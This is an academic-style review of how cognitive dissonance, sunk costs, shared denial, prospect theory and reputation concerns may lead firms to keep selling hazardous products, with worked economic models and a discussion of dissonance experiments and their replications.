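# Cognitive dissonance and escalation of commitment in firms invested in hazardous products

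## Cognitive dissonance, sunk cost and escalation of commitment

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, such as "I am a decent person" and "my product kills people", and the pressure to reduce that discomfort. Escalation of commitment is continuing or expanding a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Psychologists developed the theory of cognitive dissonance in the 1950s to explain how people fit their beliefs to what they have already done. In the 1970s, management researchers used it to explain why executives put more money into losing investments. Together, the two ideas suggest that executives whose firm has money and reputation tied up in a hazardous product, such as asbestos or cigarettes, may come to believe that it is safer than the evidence indicates and go on selling it in good faith.

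Managers may keep selling a hazardous product because they sincerely believe it is safe, because they cannot face writing off what they have spent, or because they know the danger but the people it injures are not the people who profit. These motives look the same from outside, since the product stays on sale in each case, and telling them apart is much of the difficulty in studying the subject.

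### Festinger's theory

Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) divides what people think into elements, which are bits of knowledge, opinion or belief about themselves and the world. Two elements are dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other. "I smoke" and "smoking is bad for me" are dissonant because someone who believes the second would be expected not to smoke. The amount of dissonance depends on how important the elements are and on what proportion of the relevant elements conflict, weighted by importance. A product manager who knows of a worrying study but also thinks about a good salary, grateful customers and local jobs therefore has less dissonance than one who thinks only about the study.

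Festinger compared the discomfort of dissonance to hunger. It pushes people to relieve it and to avoid information that would make it worse. Easing the conflict is called dissonance reduction, and a smoker can do it by giving up, concluding that the research is bad, collecting reasons in favour of smoking, or deciding that the matter is not very important. A cigarette maker's executives have much the same choices, except that they would withdraw the product instead of giving up smoking.

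Festinger argued that people reduce dissonance by changing whichever belief or behavior least resists change. Behavior resists change when changing it is painful or involves a loss, when it is otherwise satisfying, or when the person cannot change it. A belief resists change when the reality behind it is plain, as with the location of a building one sees every day. Evidence that a product causes disease is seldom that plain. It tends to consist of statistics about illnesses with several causes, and to appear years after the exposure. Doubting a study is easier than closing a factory, so Festinger's theory suggests that the belief will change first.

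*Cognitive dissonance in tobacco smokers* (1991) reports a questionnaire study of 186 people. Smokers did not differ from non-smokers and ex-smokers in how much they knew about the effects of smoking, and they rated their own risk of lung cancer higher than the other groups rated theirs. But they rated it lower than the average Australian smoker's risk. Unless the smokers in the sample happened to smoke lightly, some of them were wrong about their own risk rather than about the science. A survey of this kind cannot show whether smoking had lowered their estimates or whether people with low estimates were more likely to smoke.

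Dissonance is easier to reduce in a group. Festinger argued that when people who associate with one another all have the same conflict, each easily finds support for the comfortable belief, and the group can keep believing it despite evidence that would otherwise change its members' minds. The staff of a firm with one main product fit this description fairly well.

Another part of the theory fits the self-deceived executive less well. Festinger imagined a man who dislikes comic books but accepts a million dollars to say in public that he likes them. The man feels almost no dissonance, because the money justifies what he did, so he has little reason to change his mind. Private opinion should shift most when the reward is just large enough to secure the behaviour. If so, a very well-paid executive could keep selling a dangerous product with a fairly accurate idea of the danger, while a modestly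 paid company scientist came to believe it was safe.

### From discomfort to escalation

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, use a story about two friends and a football game to explain why sunk costs should not affect decisions. One friend has won a free ticket and the other has paid $12 for his. When a blizzard begins, the winner decides to stay at home, but his friend wants to go so as not to waste the $12. That money is gone whether he goes or not, so the only question left is whether the game is worth going out in the snow for. The friend who paid is showing the sunk-cost effect, because he is more willing to continue after spending more, although the future costs and benefits are the same for both.

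Barry Staw, a management scholar, tied this kind of behaviour to dissonance. In a 1976 experiment, business students who felt responsible for a failed investment put more money into it than students whose earlier choice had done well. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people persist to show that their earlier decision was right, and developed the explanation in a 1981 article. It is uncertain how well the famous experiment holds up. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two later attempts to repeat it, one with mixed results and one that failed.

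*Escalation of Commitment*, an encyclopedia entry by Kelly and Milkman, describes how self-justification is supposed to work. Bad results conflict with a manager's wish to see herself as competent. She eases the conflict by persuading herself that the venture will recover if she invests more. Once committed, she notices and overweights evidence for her decision and may underestimate its problems. This is motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants.

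Kelly and Milkman also give explanations of escalation that don't require a false belief. One is loss aversion, which means that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and people facing a loss take risks to avoid making it final. Another is impression management, in which a manager may know she should stop but continues because stopping would make her look inconsistent or incompetent.

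Applied to a dangerous product, the self-justification account is that people who have invested in it feel discomfort when evidence of danger appears, lower their estimate of the danger, and so continue to sell. Arkes and Blumer provide a little support for a connection between investment and people's estimates. They asked students to imagine running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. Students who read that the company had invested $10 million and was nine-tenths of the way through gave the plane a 41 per cent chance of financial success, compared with 34 per cent among students who read that it had yet to start. The gap is modest, and some of it may be sensible, since a nearly finished plane could be the better bet. Arkes and Blumer also could not tell whether the higher estimate encouraged people to continue or followed from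 their decision to do so. If it followed, people first go on selling a dangerous product and then find reasons to think it safe.

A harder problem is that Staw studied investments that lose money, whereas a dangerous product may be very profitable. A bad investment threatens a manager's belief that she is competent, but a lethal product threatens her belief that she is decent. The harm may also appear decades later, in hospitals, while a loss shows up in the firm's accounts within the year. People may plausibly react to both conflicts in similar ways, but the research on losing investments does not establish that they do.

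Only the people in a firm, such as its managers and scientists, can feel the discomfort of dissonance, and a decision to keep selling a hazardous product usually passes through many of them. Kelly and Milkman report that groups are less likely than individuals to escalate, since someone may object, but that groups go further than individuals when they do escalate.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has spent $800m on a product and cannot recover any of it. Continuing to sell the product will earn another $300m. With probability *p* the product causes harm worth $2bn, of which the firm would pay $500m. Stopping earns nothing and causes no further harm.

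If the firm counts all the harm, continuing is worth $(300 − 2,000*p*) million, so it should stop if *p* exceeds 0.15. If it counts only its own costs, continuing is worth $(300 − 500*p*) million, so it should stop only if *p* exceeds 0.6. Neither calculation includes the $800m, because the firm cannot recover it whatever it decides.

| Probability of harm | Value of continuing, counting all harm | Value of continuing, counting the firm's costs only |
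|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +$100m | +$250m |
| 0.3 | −$300m | +$150m |
| 0.7 | −$1,100m | −$50m |

If the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, managers who mean to count all the harm should stop. But if they have persuaded themselves that it is 0.1, the same calculation favours continuing by $100m, and they will continue with a clear conscience because they have misjudged the danger.

Managers who count only the firm's own costs don't need this illusion to go ahead. At a probability of 0.3 they still expect to make $150m, because three quarters of the damage is externalised harm, meaning damage that falls on people other than the firm that profits. Correcting their estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 would not change their decision, but making the firm liable for the full $2bn would.

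The sunk-cost effect can operate even when managers estimate the risk accurately and care about the victims. Managers might accept that *p* is 0.3 and count all the harm, but feel closing the project as a fresh loss of $800m. They would continue, because the expected loss from continuing is only $300m, and would stop only if *p* exceeded 0.55. If they counted only the firm's own costs, they would never stop, since even certain harm would lose the firm only $200m.

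A firm's decision to keep selling at 0.3 is compatible with all of these explanations. Even proof that its estimate was biased would not establish the cause, since a firm that had spent nothing but expected to earn $300m would also have a reason to want *p* to be low. To attribute the bias to past investment, one has to show that the estimate fell because of the money already spent rather than the money still to come.

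### When persistence is reasonable

Kelly and Milkman note that continuing after bad news is often the right decision, and they reserve the term "escalation" for cases where objective evidence indicates that going on is unwise. That condition is demanding, and people who judge a decision years later, knowing how it turned out, can easily mistake a reasonable gamble that failed for an irrational one.

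Past spending can also matter for legitimate reasons. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that in many situations it is rational to respond to sunk costs because of the information they carry, reputation, or limits on money and time. A firm that has spent most of its budget on one product may be unable to start another, and a firm that often abandons projects may struggle to find partners for the next. Projects also tend to be cheap to finish after heavy spending. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get plants under construction before opponents noticed, since nobody would then stop them. They call this reasoning irrational, and it is if it rests on the money already spent. But a plant that is nine-tenths built costs only a tenth of the total to finish, which is a good reason to consider finishing it.

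Waiting for information can also have value. In the earlier example, with *p* at 0.3 and all harm counted, continuing regardless is worth −$300m and closing at once is worth nothing. If closing is permanent, the firm may do better to pause sales and keep the factory while a $20m study settles whether the product is harmful. It would resume only if the product proved safe, which has a probability of 0.7, so this plan is worth 0.7 × 300 − 20, or $190m. Even if the firm kept selling during the study, and a tenth of the profit and a tenth of the harm fell in that period, the plan would be worth $139m. Both values depend on the firm carrying out the study and stopping if it finds harm. If the firm calls for more research but would continue whatever the research found, the plan is worth −$320m, because the study adds its cost without changing the decision.

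Ambiguous evidence seems to matter. In *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, Hantula and Bragger (1999) had people repeatedly allocate money to market a software product. Some began with clear feedback and others with ambiguous feedback, and then everyone received bad results. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback increased their spending. Having a standard by which to judge the feedback reduced the effect. This fits the view that people persist because they are honestly unsure. However, it also fits Festinger's view, since ambiguous evidence is the easiest to distort.

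### Signs of a sincere belief

Festinger faced a similar problem in telling people who had changed their minds from people who were only going along in public. He proposed watching how they behaved once the pressure was off, or asking for their opinions under a guarantee of anonymity. Historians and courts can rarely do either with company executives, but they can look for rough equivalents in the record.

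Insiders' choices about their own money, health and families are one sign of whether they believed the product was safe. An executive who uses the product at home, lets his children near it and keeps his savings in the company's shares risks his family's health and his own money if he is wrong. One who sells his shares or quietly keeps his family away from the product probably does not believe his own assurances. Shareholdings are the weaker evidence, because a deadly product can still be profitable and an executive may hold shares only for the profit.

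A firm's internal documents are usually better evidence of what its employees believed than its advertisements are. If private memos are as confident as the public statements, the confidence was probably real. The people who wrote and read memos about a hazard that the firm denied in public were not deceiving themselves about that hazard. Private writing can still be misleading, because employees also write to please their superiors and, once the firm expects lawsuits, with lawyers in mind.

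It also helps to know whether insiders sought or avoided information. People who are confident that a product is safe have no special reason to fear a test of it. In Festinger's theory, people gather information fairly impartially before a decision and become selective afterwards if the decision troubles them. Avoidance therefore suggests that someone half suspects the truth and is protecting a belief from it. But a cynic may also avoid information if the firm's liability depends on what it knew. The details can sometimes distinguish the two motives. A manager who wants the results by telephone but not on paper is avoiding a record, while one who does not want the results at all may be avoiding the knowledge.

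A belief that passes all these tests may still not have been caused by the investment. Some people thought the product was safe before they invested in it, and may have invested for that reason. Showing that the commitment changed the belief requires comparing what the same people believed before and after they committed themselves, or comparing people with and without a stake who saw the same evidence.

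## Models of how investment changes beliefs about danger

Formal models help with this problem by predicting what such comparisons should find. In two economic models, one about frightened workers and one about colleagues in a shared venture, people who have committed to something dangerous come to believe that it is safer. Prospect theory and a model of managers' reputations explain persistence without any change of belief. If either explanation is right, a firm could keep selling a hazardous product while everyone in charge judged the danger accurately.

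### Workers who talk themselves out of fear

George Akerlof and William Dickens brought cognitive dissonance into economics with *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). In their model, workers take jobs in a hazardous industry before any protective equipment exists. Working in fear is unpleasant, and workers can ease the fear by deciding that the job is safer than it is. When safety equipment worth its price later comes on the market, workers who have persuaded themselves that the job is safe see no reason to buy it.

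The argument assumes that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and keep a belief once they have adopted it. Without the last assumption, the worker could feel safe until safety equipment became available, then recognize the danger again and buy the equipment.

A simple version shows when self-deception pays. Let *q* be the true probability of an accident in each period, *A* the cost of an accident, *k* the price of the equipment and *F* the cost of working for one period in full fear. Fear shrinks in proportion as the worker lowers his believed probability from *q* towards zero. He will buy the equipment if its price is less than the accident losses and the fear that he expects it to spare him, and for that he must believe in a probability of at least *kq*/(*qA* + *F*). He therefore has two sensible options. He can believe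 that there is no danger, feel no fear and go without protection later, or he can keep just enough belief in the danger to make himself buy the equipment and put up with the fear until it arrives. He does better to deceive himself completely if

*qA* − *k* < *Fk*/(*qA* + *F*).

The left side is what the equipment would save him on average, minus its cost. The right side is the fear he must live with to be willing to buy it.

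Suppose an accident costs $100,000 and has a probability of 0.1, so the expected loss is $10,000. Suppose also that a period of full fear is as bad as losing another $10,000. Equipment priced at $8,000 would save the worker $2,000 on average. But he will buy it only if he believes the risk is at least 4 per cent, and that much fear is as bad as losing $4,000. Because this is more than the equipment would save him, he chooses to believe that he is safe. If the price falls to $5,000, the equipment saves him $5,000 and he needs to believe in a risk of only 2.5 per cent, which brings fear as bad as losing $2,500. He now buys it, although he still believes the risk is only a quarter of its true size.

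An obvious objection is that nobody plans self-deception this carefully. Dickens (1986), in *Crime and Punishment Again*, replied that an unconscious reaction can still be sensitive to its consequences. He also dropped the assumption of planning from a similar model of crime. When people automatically adopted the comfortable belief and could not keep the true one, dissonance could affect behaviour under a wider range of conditions. The result therefore doesn't depend on careful foresight, which may even limit it.

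In Dickens's crime model, people who obey the law when the penalty is light have to persuade themselves that crime isn't worthwhile, and this belief restrains them later when a tempting opportunity appears. A heavy penalty removes the need for such persuasion. In his numerical example, raising the penalty from 1,043 to 1,500 units increases the share of people who take such an opportunity from 4 to 35 per cent. Festinger makes a similar point about a man paid a million dollars to praise comic books, whose private opinion doesn't change because the money is reason enough to praise them. By the same reasoning, a strict safety rule might make a manufacturer fit a guard to its machines without convincing its managers that the guard is necessary.

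*An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance* (Yang, 2025) gives a more general model and illustrates it with a worker at a chemical plant. He thinks a chemical he handles is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. Working there for one period is worth 2 to him if it is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, or −1 on average. During a slump his only alternative is worth −4, so he takes the job. When the slump ends, he can leave for something worth 0, which he should do if he still thinks the odds are even. But if he has meanwhile lowered his estimate of the probability that the chemical is poisonous to below one third, he stays because he now expects the job to be worth more than 0.

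The worker adopts the belief that maximizes how good his past choice looks, minus a penalty for departing from his original belief. Yang measures the penalty by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and uses a number *θ* for the strength of the wish for reassurance. If the worker thinks only about the period he has already worked, the probability he assigns to poison becomes 1/(1 + e^(6*θ*)). It stays at 0.5 when *θ* is zero. It falls to 0.35 when *θ* is 0.1, and he still leaves, but when *θ* is 0.2 it falls to 0.23 and he stays.

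This worker made no mistake, because taking the job in the slump was at least as good as the alternative whether or not the chemical was poisonous, and he has received no news since. In Staw's self-justification account, by contrast, people are defending a decision that has turned out badly. If Yang is right, beliefs about danger can drift even at a firm whose product is doing well. Yang also finds that good information improves decisions, while poor information can make them worse by provoking the need for reassurance. A weak, worrying study of a product might therefore do more harm than no study.

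There is some evidence that workers misjudge danger in the way Akerlof and Dickens supposed. Singleton, in *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, compared workers' reports of their exposure to death on the job with the actual risk. Among those without a high school diploma, the two were almost unrelated, which would happen if people in more dangerous occupations underestimated the risk. But these workers may have underestimated it before they took the job. Chikitani points out that people who are optimistic about a hazard are more likely to take a job that involves it, so a dangerous workplace will have many optimists even if nobody's beliefs changed after they started.

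The model is harder to apply to executives, because the worker in it is the person who gets hurt, and executives are seldom exposed to the hazard. They might instead want to escape guilt or dread of a lawsuit. Because a mistaken belief harms them far less than it harms the worker, in the model they have less reason to avoid self-deception. An executive who would feel guilty about the victims but would pay almost nothing towards their losses has much to gain from believing the product safe, whereas one who would feel no guilt has no need to believe it. Shifting harm onto others can therefore encourage self-deception, although it looks like an alternative to it.

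The model also has little bearing on sunk costs. The worker's fear depends on the danger he faces each day, not on what he spent to get the job, so a worker assigned to the plant by the firm would be just as frightened.

### Denial that spreads between colleagues

Most decisions about a hazardous product involve people who depend on one another. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asks when one person's denial makes denial more attractive to everyone else. In his model, several people work on a joint project and receive the same news about it. Each can accept bad news or put it out of mind, and then chooses whether to keep working. Each person's result depends on their own work with weight *α* and on their colleagues' work with weight 1 − *α*. Until the result comes in, they enjoy hope or suffer dread, depending on what they expect.

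In this model, denial spreads only because a colleague's mistake changes how unpleasant the truth is. A mistake that will hurt me makes the truth worse and gives me more reason to avoid it, while one that will help me makes the truth easier to bear. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. People learn nothing from what their colleagues do, because everyone has seen the same news, and one person's work doesn't make another's more productive.

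In one example, two partners, Ana and Ben, each pay 0.5 to keep working on a project. Each partner's work earns each of them 1 if the project is sound and costs each of them 2 if it is unsound. The news about the project is good nine times in ten, and hope and dread matter to the partners as much as the eventual result.

Suppose the news is bad, and Ben accepts it and stops working. Ana can stop too and lose nothing. If she instead puts the news out of her mind and keeps working, the effort lowers her payoff by 0.5 and the eventual loss lowers it by 2, but her enjoyment of expecting to gain 2 in the meantime raises it by 2. Her total is −0.5, so she does better to accept the news.

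Now suppose Ben ignores the news and carries on. If Ana accepts the news, she will stop, but she will still lose 2 from Ben's work, and dreading that loss lowers her payoff by another 2, for a total of −4. If she joins him in denial, she loses 0.5 to the effort and eventually another 4, because both of them are now doing damage. Until then, however, she has hope. She knows that she tends to forget bad news, so she gives the project only a nine in ten chance of being sound, and her expectations are worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4, or 1.4. Her total is −3.1, which is better than −4, so she joins him.

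Ben is in the same position, so the partnership can settle into either shared realism or shared denial. Both would be better off facing the facts together, but neither wants to do it alone. The general condition for this to be possible is

(1 − *q*)(*θ*<sub>H</sub> − *θ*<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*<sub>L</sub>),

where *q* is the probability of good news, *θ*<sub>H</sub> is the value of the project after good news and *θ*<sub>L</sub> is its value after bad news. The right side is the damage that colleagues' mistaken work does to each person. The left side is small when the project looked promising from the start. For Ana and Ben, *q* is 0.9, *α* is a half, *θ*<sub>H</sub> is 2 and *θ*<sub>L</sub> is −4, so the condition is 0.6 < 2 and it holds comfortably. Hope and dread must also be neither too weak nor too strong. In this example they have to count for between about 0.74 and 1.25 times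 as much as the result itself. Below that range people always face the facts, and above it they never fully do.

Denial is less contagious when the bad outcome is only disappointing. Suppose *θ*<sub>L</sub> is 0.4 instead of −4, so that continuing isn't worth Ana's own effort but Ben's work still does her a little good. If she is in the habit of denial, she gains 1.52 from it when Ben is a realist and 1.34 when he is in denial too. She will be in denial either way, but his denial slightly weakens her motive. Bénabou contrasts banks making ordinary mortgages, which stay profitable in a mild recession, with firms such as Enron and Lehman Brothers, where a bad outcome would cost employees their jobs, savings and reputations.

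A hazardous product differs from the Enron case because much of the damage falls on people outside the firm, while the condition requires the loss to fall on people inside the group. In the earlier example of the firm with $800m sunk, a product certain to cause harm lost the firm money only because it had to pay a quarter of the damage. With no liability, *θ*<sub>L</sub> would have been positive for everyone on the payroll, and a colleague's denial would have benefited the firm. Bénabou's argument therefore applies best to firms that the harm could ruin. Liability gives managers a reason to take care, but it also gives them a loss to dread and therefore a motive for shared denial.

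Whether heavier losses eventually make people more realistic depends on how closely their outcomes are linked. A worse outcome makes each person's own mistakes more harmful to them, which favours realism, but it also makes colleagues' mistakes more frightening. Bénabou shows that when people's outcomes are closely linked, or when they began with high hopes, this fear can outweigh the incentive to be realistic, and worse news can push a realistic group into denial.

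He also considers hierarchies, where a worker may lose her job if her manager is too optimistic, but the manager loses little if the worker is. Both denial and realism therefore spread mostly from managers to workers. Workers do not need orders to share their manager's view of a product, because the manager's mistakes will hurt them whether or not they see the danger.

Past investment plays a more direct role in Bénabou's version for asset markets. Suppose an investor who owns ten unfinished houses is deciding whether to build another when bad news arrives. If he ignores the news, he risks a loss on one more house, but if he accepts it, he has to admit that all his houses are worth less. The more houses he already owns, the more comforting denial is, and the smaller the potential loss from it is by comparison. This is the clearest formal link between having invested and believing what one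 wants to believe. It isn't strictly a sunk-cost effect, because the ten houses influence his belief only through value that could still rise or fall. Money that was gone whatever happened would have no influence. A firm's factories and reputation are usually more like the houses, since their value can still change.

Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues that fits the model. In the housing boom before 2008, mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a home at the peak than property lawyers or analysts of other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. People who knew that the market was about to collapse would probably not have acted this way, so the study is good evidence that these managers believed in the market. It is weaker evidence that their jobs caused the belief, since people who were already confident in housing may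 have chosen those jobs.

### Getting back to even

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risks. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, often their starting position, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Glen Whyte applied the theory to escalation in *Escalating Commitment to a Course of Action* (1986). He argued that a manager with a failing project sees a choice between a certain loss now and a gamble that might erase the loss. People who already have losses tend to take the gamble.

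Suppose a manager has lost $100m on a project. He can stop there, or spend another $20m for a 15 per cent chance of getting everything back. Continuing would leave him $102m down on average, so he should stop. But if the pain of a loss grows with the square root of its size, the pain of stopping is 10, while the expected pain of continuing is 0.85 × √120, or about 9.3. He therefore continues, even though he correctly estimates the chance of success at 15 per cent.

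The project attracts the manager because it gives him a chance to break even. If he is instead offered a project that is equally likely to leave him $84m or $120m down, the average loss is again $102m, but the pain comes to slightly more than 10 and he stops. None of the other models predicts that he would treat these two projects differently. The second distinctive prediction is that his decision depends on how he accounts for the $100m. If he treats it as gone and counts from zero, the first project becomes a 15 per cent chance of winning $100m and an 85 per cent chance of losing $20m. That gamble loses $2m on average, and he turns it down.

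Prospect theory doesn't require the manager to be responsible for the original decision. A manager who inherited the project would gamble too if she adopted its accounts as her own. In *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, Morgan and Hansen (2006) tested prospect theory against self-justification, framing the choices the same way for every group. Prospect theory predicted escalation better, although they claimed this only for the situation they tested.

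When a hazardous product makes money, it isn't clear that anyone faces a loss. Managers might feel one when lawsuits threaten, or when they compare a cautious plan with the profits they had expected. But a theory that lets the reference point be past spending, last year's profit or next year's target can explain almost any decision to continue. It is testable only if researchers choose the reference point before they look at what managers did.

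### Protecting a reputation

In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut (1989) explain escalation by managers' concern for their careers, without assuming that managers are deluded or unusually fond of risk. In their model, a manager chooses a project and later learns privately that the firm should abandon it. Because able managers make better initial choices, abandoning the project suggests to employers that she is not very able. If that would damage her career enough, she keeps the project going.

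Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers pick a sound project 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Being thought certainly able is worth $6m to a manager over her career. If managers with failing projects always continue, employers learn nothing when a manager continues, so they put the chance that she is able at one half, which is worth $3m to her. If she stops, they infer that her project was unsound, and the chance that she is able falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one sixth, which is worth $1m. Stopping therefore costs her $2m. If continuing costs the firm $50m and she bears 1 per cent of that through her shares, she loses $500,000, which is less than she would lose by stopping, so she continues.

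If employers knew that the project was failing, the manager would have no reputation to protect by continuing. Even a good chance of exposure may be enough to stop her. If employers had an 80 per cent chance of finding out before it affected her pay, concealment would be worth only $400,000 to her and she would stop. Products that cause disease decades later therefore suit this kind of concealment, because the manager may have retired before anyone can judge her choice.

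A firm might reason the same way about its customers and the courts, and keep selling a product for fear that withdrawing it would look like an admission that it was dangerous all along. This extends the model beyond career concerns, and it holds only if outsiders don't already have the evidence.

### Predictions that could separate the models

Confidential estimates of the danger can help distinguish between the models, because managers giving them have no need to keep up appearances. Under prospect theory and the reputation model, managers who continue should privately give the same estimate as informed outsiders. In the models of Akerlof and Dickens and of Bénabou, they should sincerely give a lower one. An estimate that is too low could still be an honest error, but Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, suggest some ways to recognise a motivated one. A motivated estimate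 leans in the direction that suits the person, who responds to a challenge with anger, whereas someone who was merely mistaken would welcome more data. On politically charged questions, people who are good at analysis are often better at explaining away unwelcome evidence, so a company's toxicologists might be among the last people there to admit a danger.

Paying people for accurate estimates should shift a motivated belief by making mistakes more expensive. In the example of Ana and Ben, Ana needs no payment to face the facts if Ben is a realist, but if he is a denier, she would need an immediate reward of more than 0.9 to give up complete denial. Payment may not be enough in practice. Bénabou cites an experiment by Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec in which people who stood to earn money for accurate predictions still reversed them when their stake in the outcome changed. Also, when a disease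 develops slowly, nobody can tell for decades which estimates were correct.

Payment would have no effect on the manager who wants to break even, since he already knows the odds. It might persuade the manager who is protecting her reputation to disclose what she knows. In the example above, she would need more than $1.5m, the $2m she would lose by stopping minus the $500,000 she would save. If the payment worked, it could appear to have corrected a false belief when it had only persuaded her to report what she already believed. Researchers would need to compare public and confidential estimates to tell the difference.

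Replacing the manager only partly distinguishes the models. The reputation model predicts most clearly that a successor will be more willing to stop the project, because stopping it reveals nothing about her own judgement. Prospect theory predicts the same if she does not count her predecessor's losses as her own, and so does self-justification, since she has no earlier decision to defend. In Bénabou's model, a newcomer with the same stake and the same colleagues soon has the same reasons for denial, unless she is senior enough for the others to depend on her. Data on firms that replaced their managers can therefore show that something about the old manager mattered, but not that it was a false belief.

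| Model | Does belief change? | Does responsibility matter? | Does replacing the manager help? | Does paying for accuracy help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akerlof and Dickens | Yes | No, exposure to the danger is enough | Only until the newcomer needs reassurance too | Yes, if it outweighs the fear and comes before the belief sets |
| Bénabou | Yes | No, a stake in the result is enough | Mainly if the manager leads the group | Yes, but it takes more when colleagues are in denial |
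| Prospect theory | No | No, being in the red is enough | Yes, if the successor counts from zero | No |
| Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut | No | Yes | Yes | Only by buying disclosure, if it outweighs the damage to reputation |

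## Experiments on cognitive dissonance and their replications

Akerlof and Dickens, like Bénabou, assume that people come to believe what suits what they are already doing. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1950s, usually by getting students to say or write something they disagree with and then asking for their real opinion. The experiments don't involve selling dangerous products, but a company scientist who has to write reassuring statements about a product is in a similar position to the students, and the results bear on whether she would come to believe those statements herself.

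### The $1 lie

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) gave 71 male students at Stanford two tedious half-hour tasks: filling and emptying a tray of spools, then turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that the study was about how expectations affect performance. He said that an assistant usually told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were, but could not come that day, and offered the student either $1 or $20 to do it instead. Students who agreed told a young woman, who was secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. A control group did the tasks but told no lie.

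Afterwards an interviewer, who didn't know which group each student was in, asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The interview appeared to belong to a separate survey by the psychology department, so students had little reason to keep up the story. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the $20 group and +1.35 in the $1 group.

The $20 group changed their opinions less than the $1 group, which fits Festinger's view that a large reward leaves little dissonance to reduce. If people simply learned to like whatever paid well, the $20 group would have changed more. Festinger and Carlsmith wrote the proportion of conflicting thoughts as *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is the weight of thoughts that conflict with having told the lie and *C* is the weight of thoughts that fit with it. Suppose that knowing the tasks were dull gives *D* a weight of 4.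 If *C* is 1 for a $1 payment and 12 for a $20 payment, the ratio is 0.8 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

With 20 students in each group, the result is imprecise. The difference between the $1 and $20 groups is about 0.7 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.3. Festinger and Carlsmith also left 11 students out of the analysis, seven of them from the $1 group. Some had become suspicious, but others had refused the money or told the woman that the tasks were boring. People who balk at telling a lie are probably less likely to come to believe it, so leaving them out may have made the effect look larger.

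### Bem's alternative

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that the students need not have felt any discomfort. He suggested that people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. A student who praised the tasks for a dollar concludes that he quite liked them, while one who got $20 concludes that he did it for the money. When Bem described the experiment to outsiders, who had no conflict of their own to resolve, they guessed the same pattern of opinions.

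On this view, a manager who has sold a product for years might infer from her own conduct that she thinks it safe, even if she feels no guilt. This is most plausible if she never had a firm opinion. Someone who has read the toxicology reports doesn't need to infer her opinion of them from her behaviour.

In a 1974 experiment, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a pill with no active ingredient to test whether discomfort contributes to opinion change. Those who expected the pill to make them tense hardly changed their opinions after writing an essay against their own views, apparently because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Bem's theory does not predict that the pill would make a difference.

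### The replication in 39 laboratories

By then researchers had mostly stopped varying the payment and were instead varying people's freedom to refuse. Someone ordered to write an essay can blame the order, much as someone paid $20 can point to the money, but someone who agreed freely has no such excuse and should change her opinion more. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes how researchers came to see choice as necessary for the effect and as a way to distinguish dissonance from rival explanations. If people are persuaded merely by the arguments they think up, for example, it shouldn't matter whether they volunteered.

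In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) adapted a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper and ran it with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In the 1983 experiment, students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus. It had only 30 participants and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, several times the size of a typical effect in social psychology.

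In nearly all the laboratories, students first said how far they agreed with various university policies, including an increase in tuition fees. At least a week later, they came to the laboratory and read that a committee was considering a substantial increase in fees and wanted only arguments in favour, because it already had enough against. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, which they believed the committee would see. Two laboratories used other unpopular policies, such as classes at 6 a.m.

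The experimenter told students in the low-choice group to begin. In the high-choice group, he reminded them that the task was voluntary, asked whether they were willing to do it and had them sign a form. Students in the third group had the same freedom to refuse, but wrote a neutral essay suggesting other topics for future committees. Everyone then rated the fee increase again.

| Average rating | High choice, essay for the increase | Low choice, essay for the increase | High choice, neutral essay |
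|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the increase after (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Discomfort while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Conflict while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students in the high-choice group felt freer, but they changed their opinions no more than those who had been told to write. The difference in change was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11. Earlier reviews had put the effect at between 0.5 and 0.8, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation. Leaving out students who refused to write or argued against the increase did not change the conclusion. The result is also a problem for Bem's account, which predicts less change in students told to write,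 because what people do under orders should tell them little about their own attitudes.

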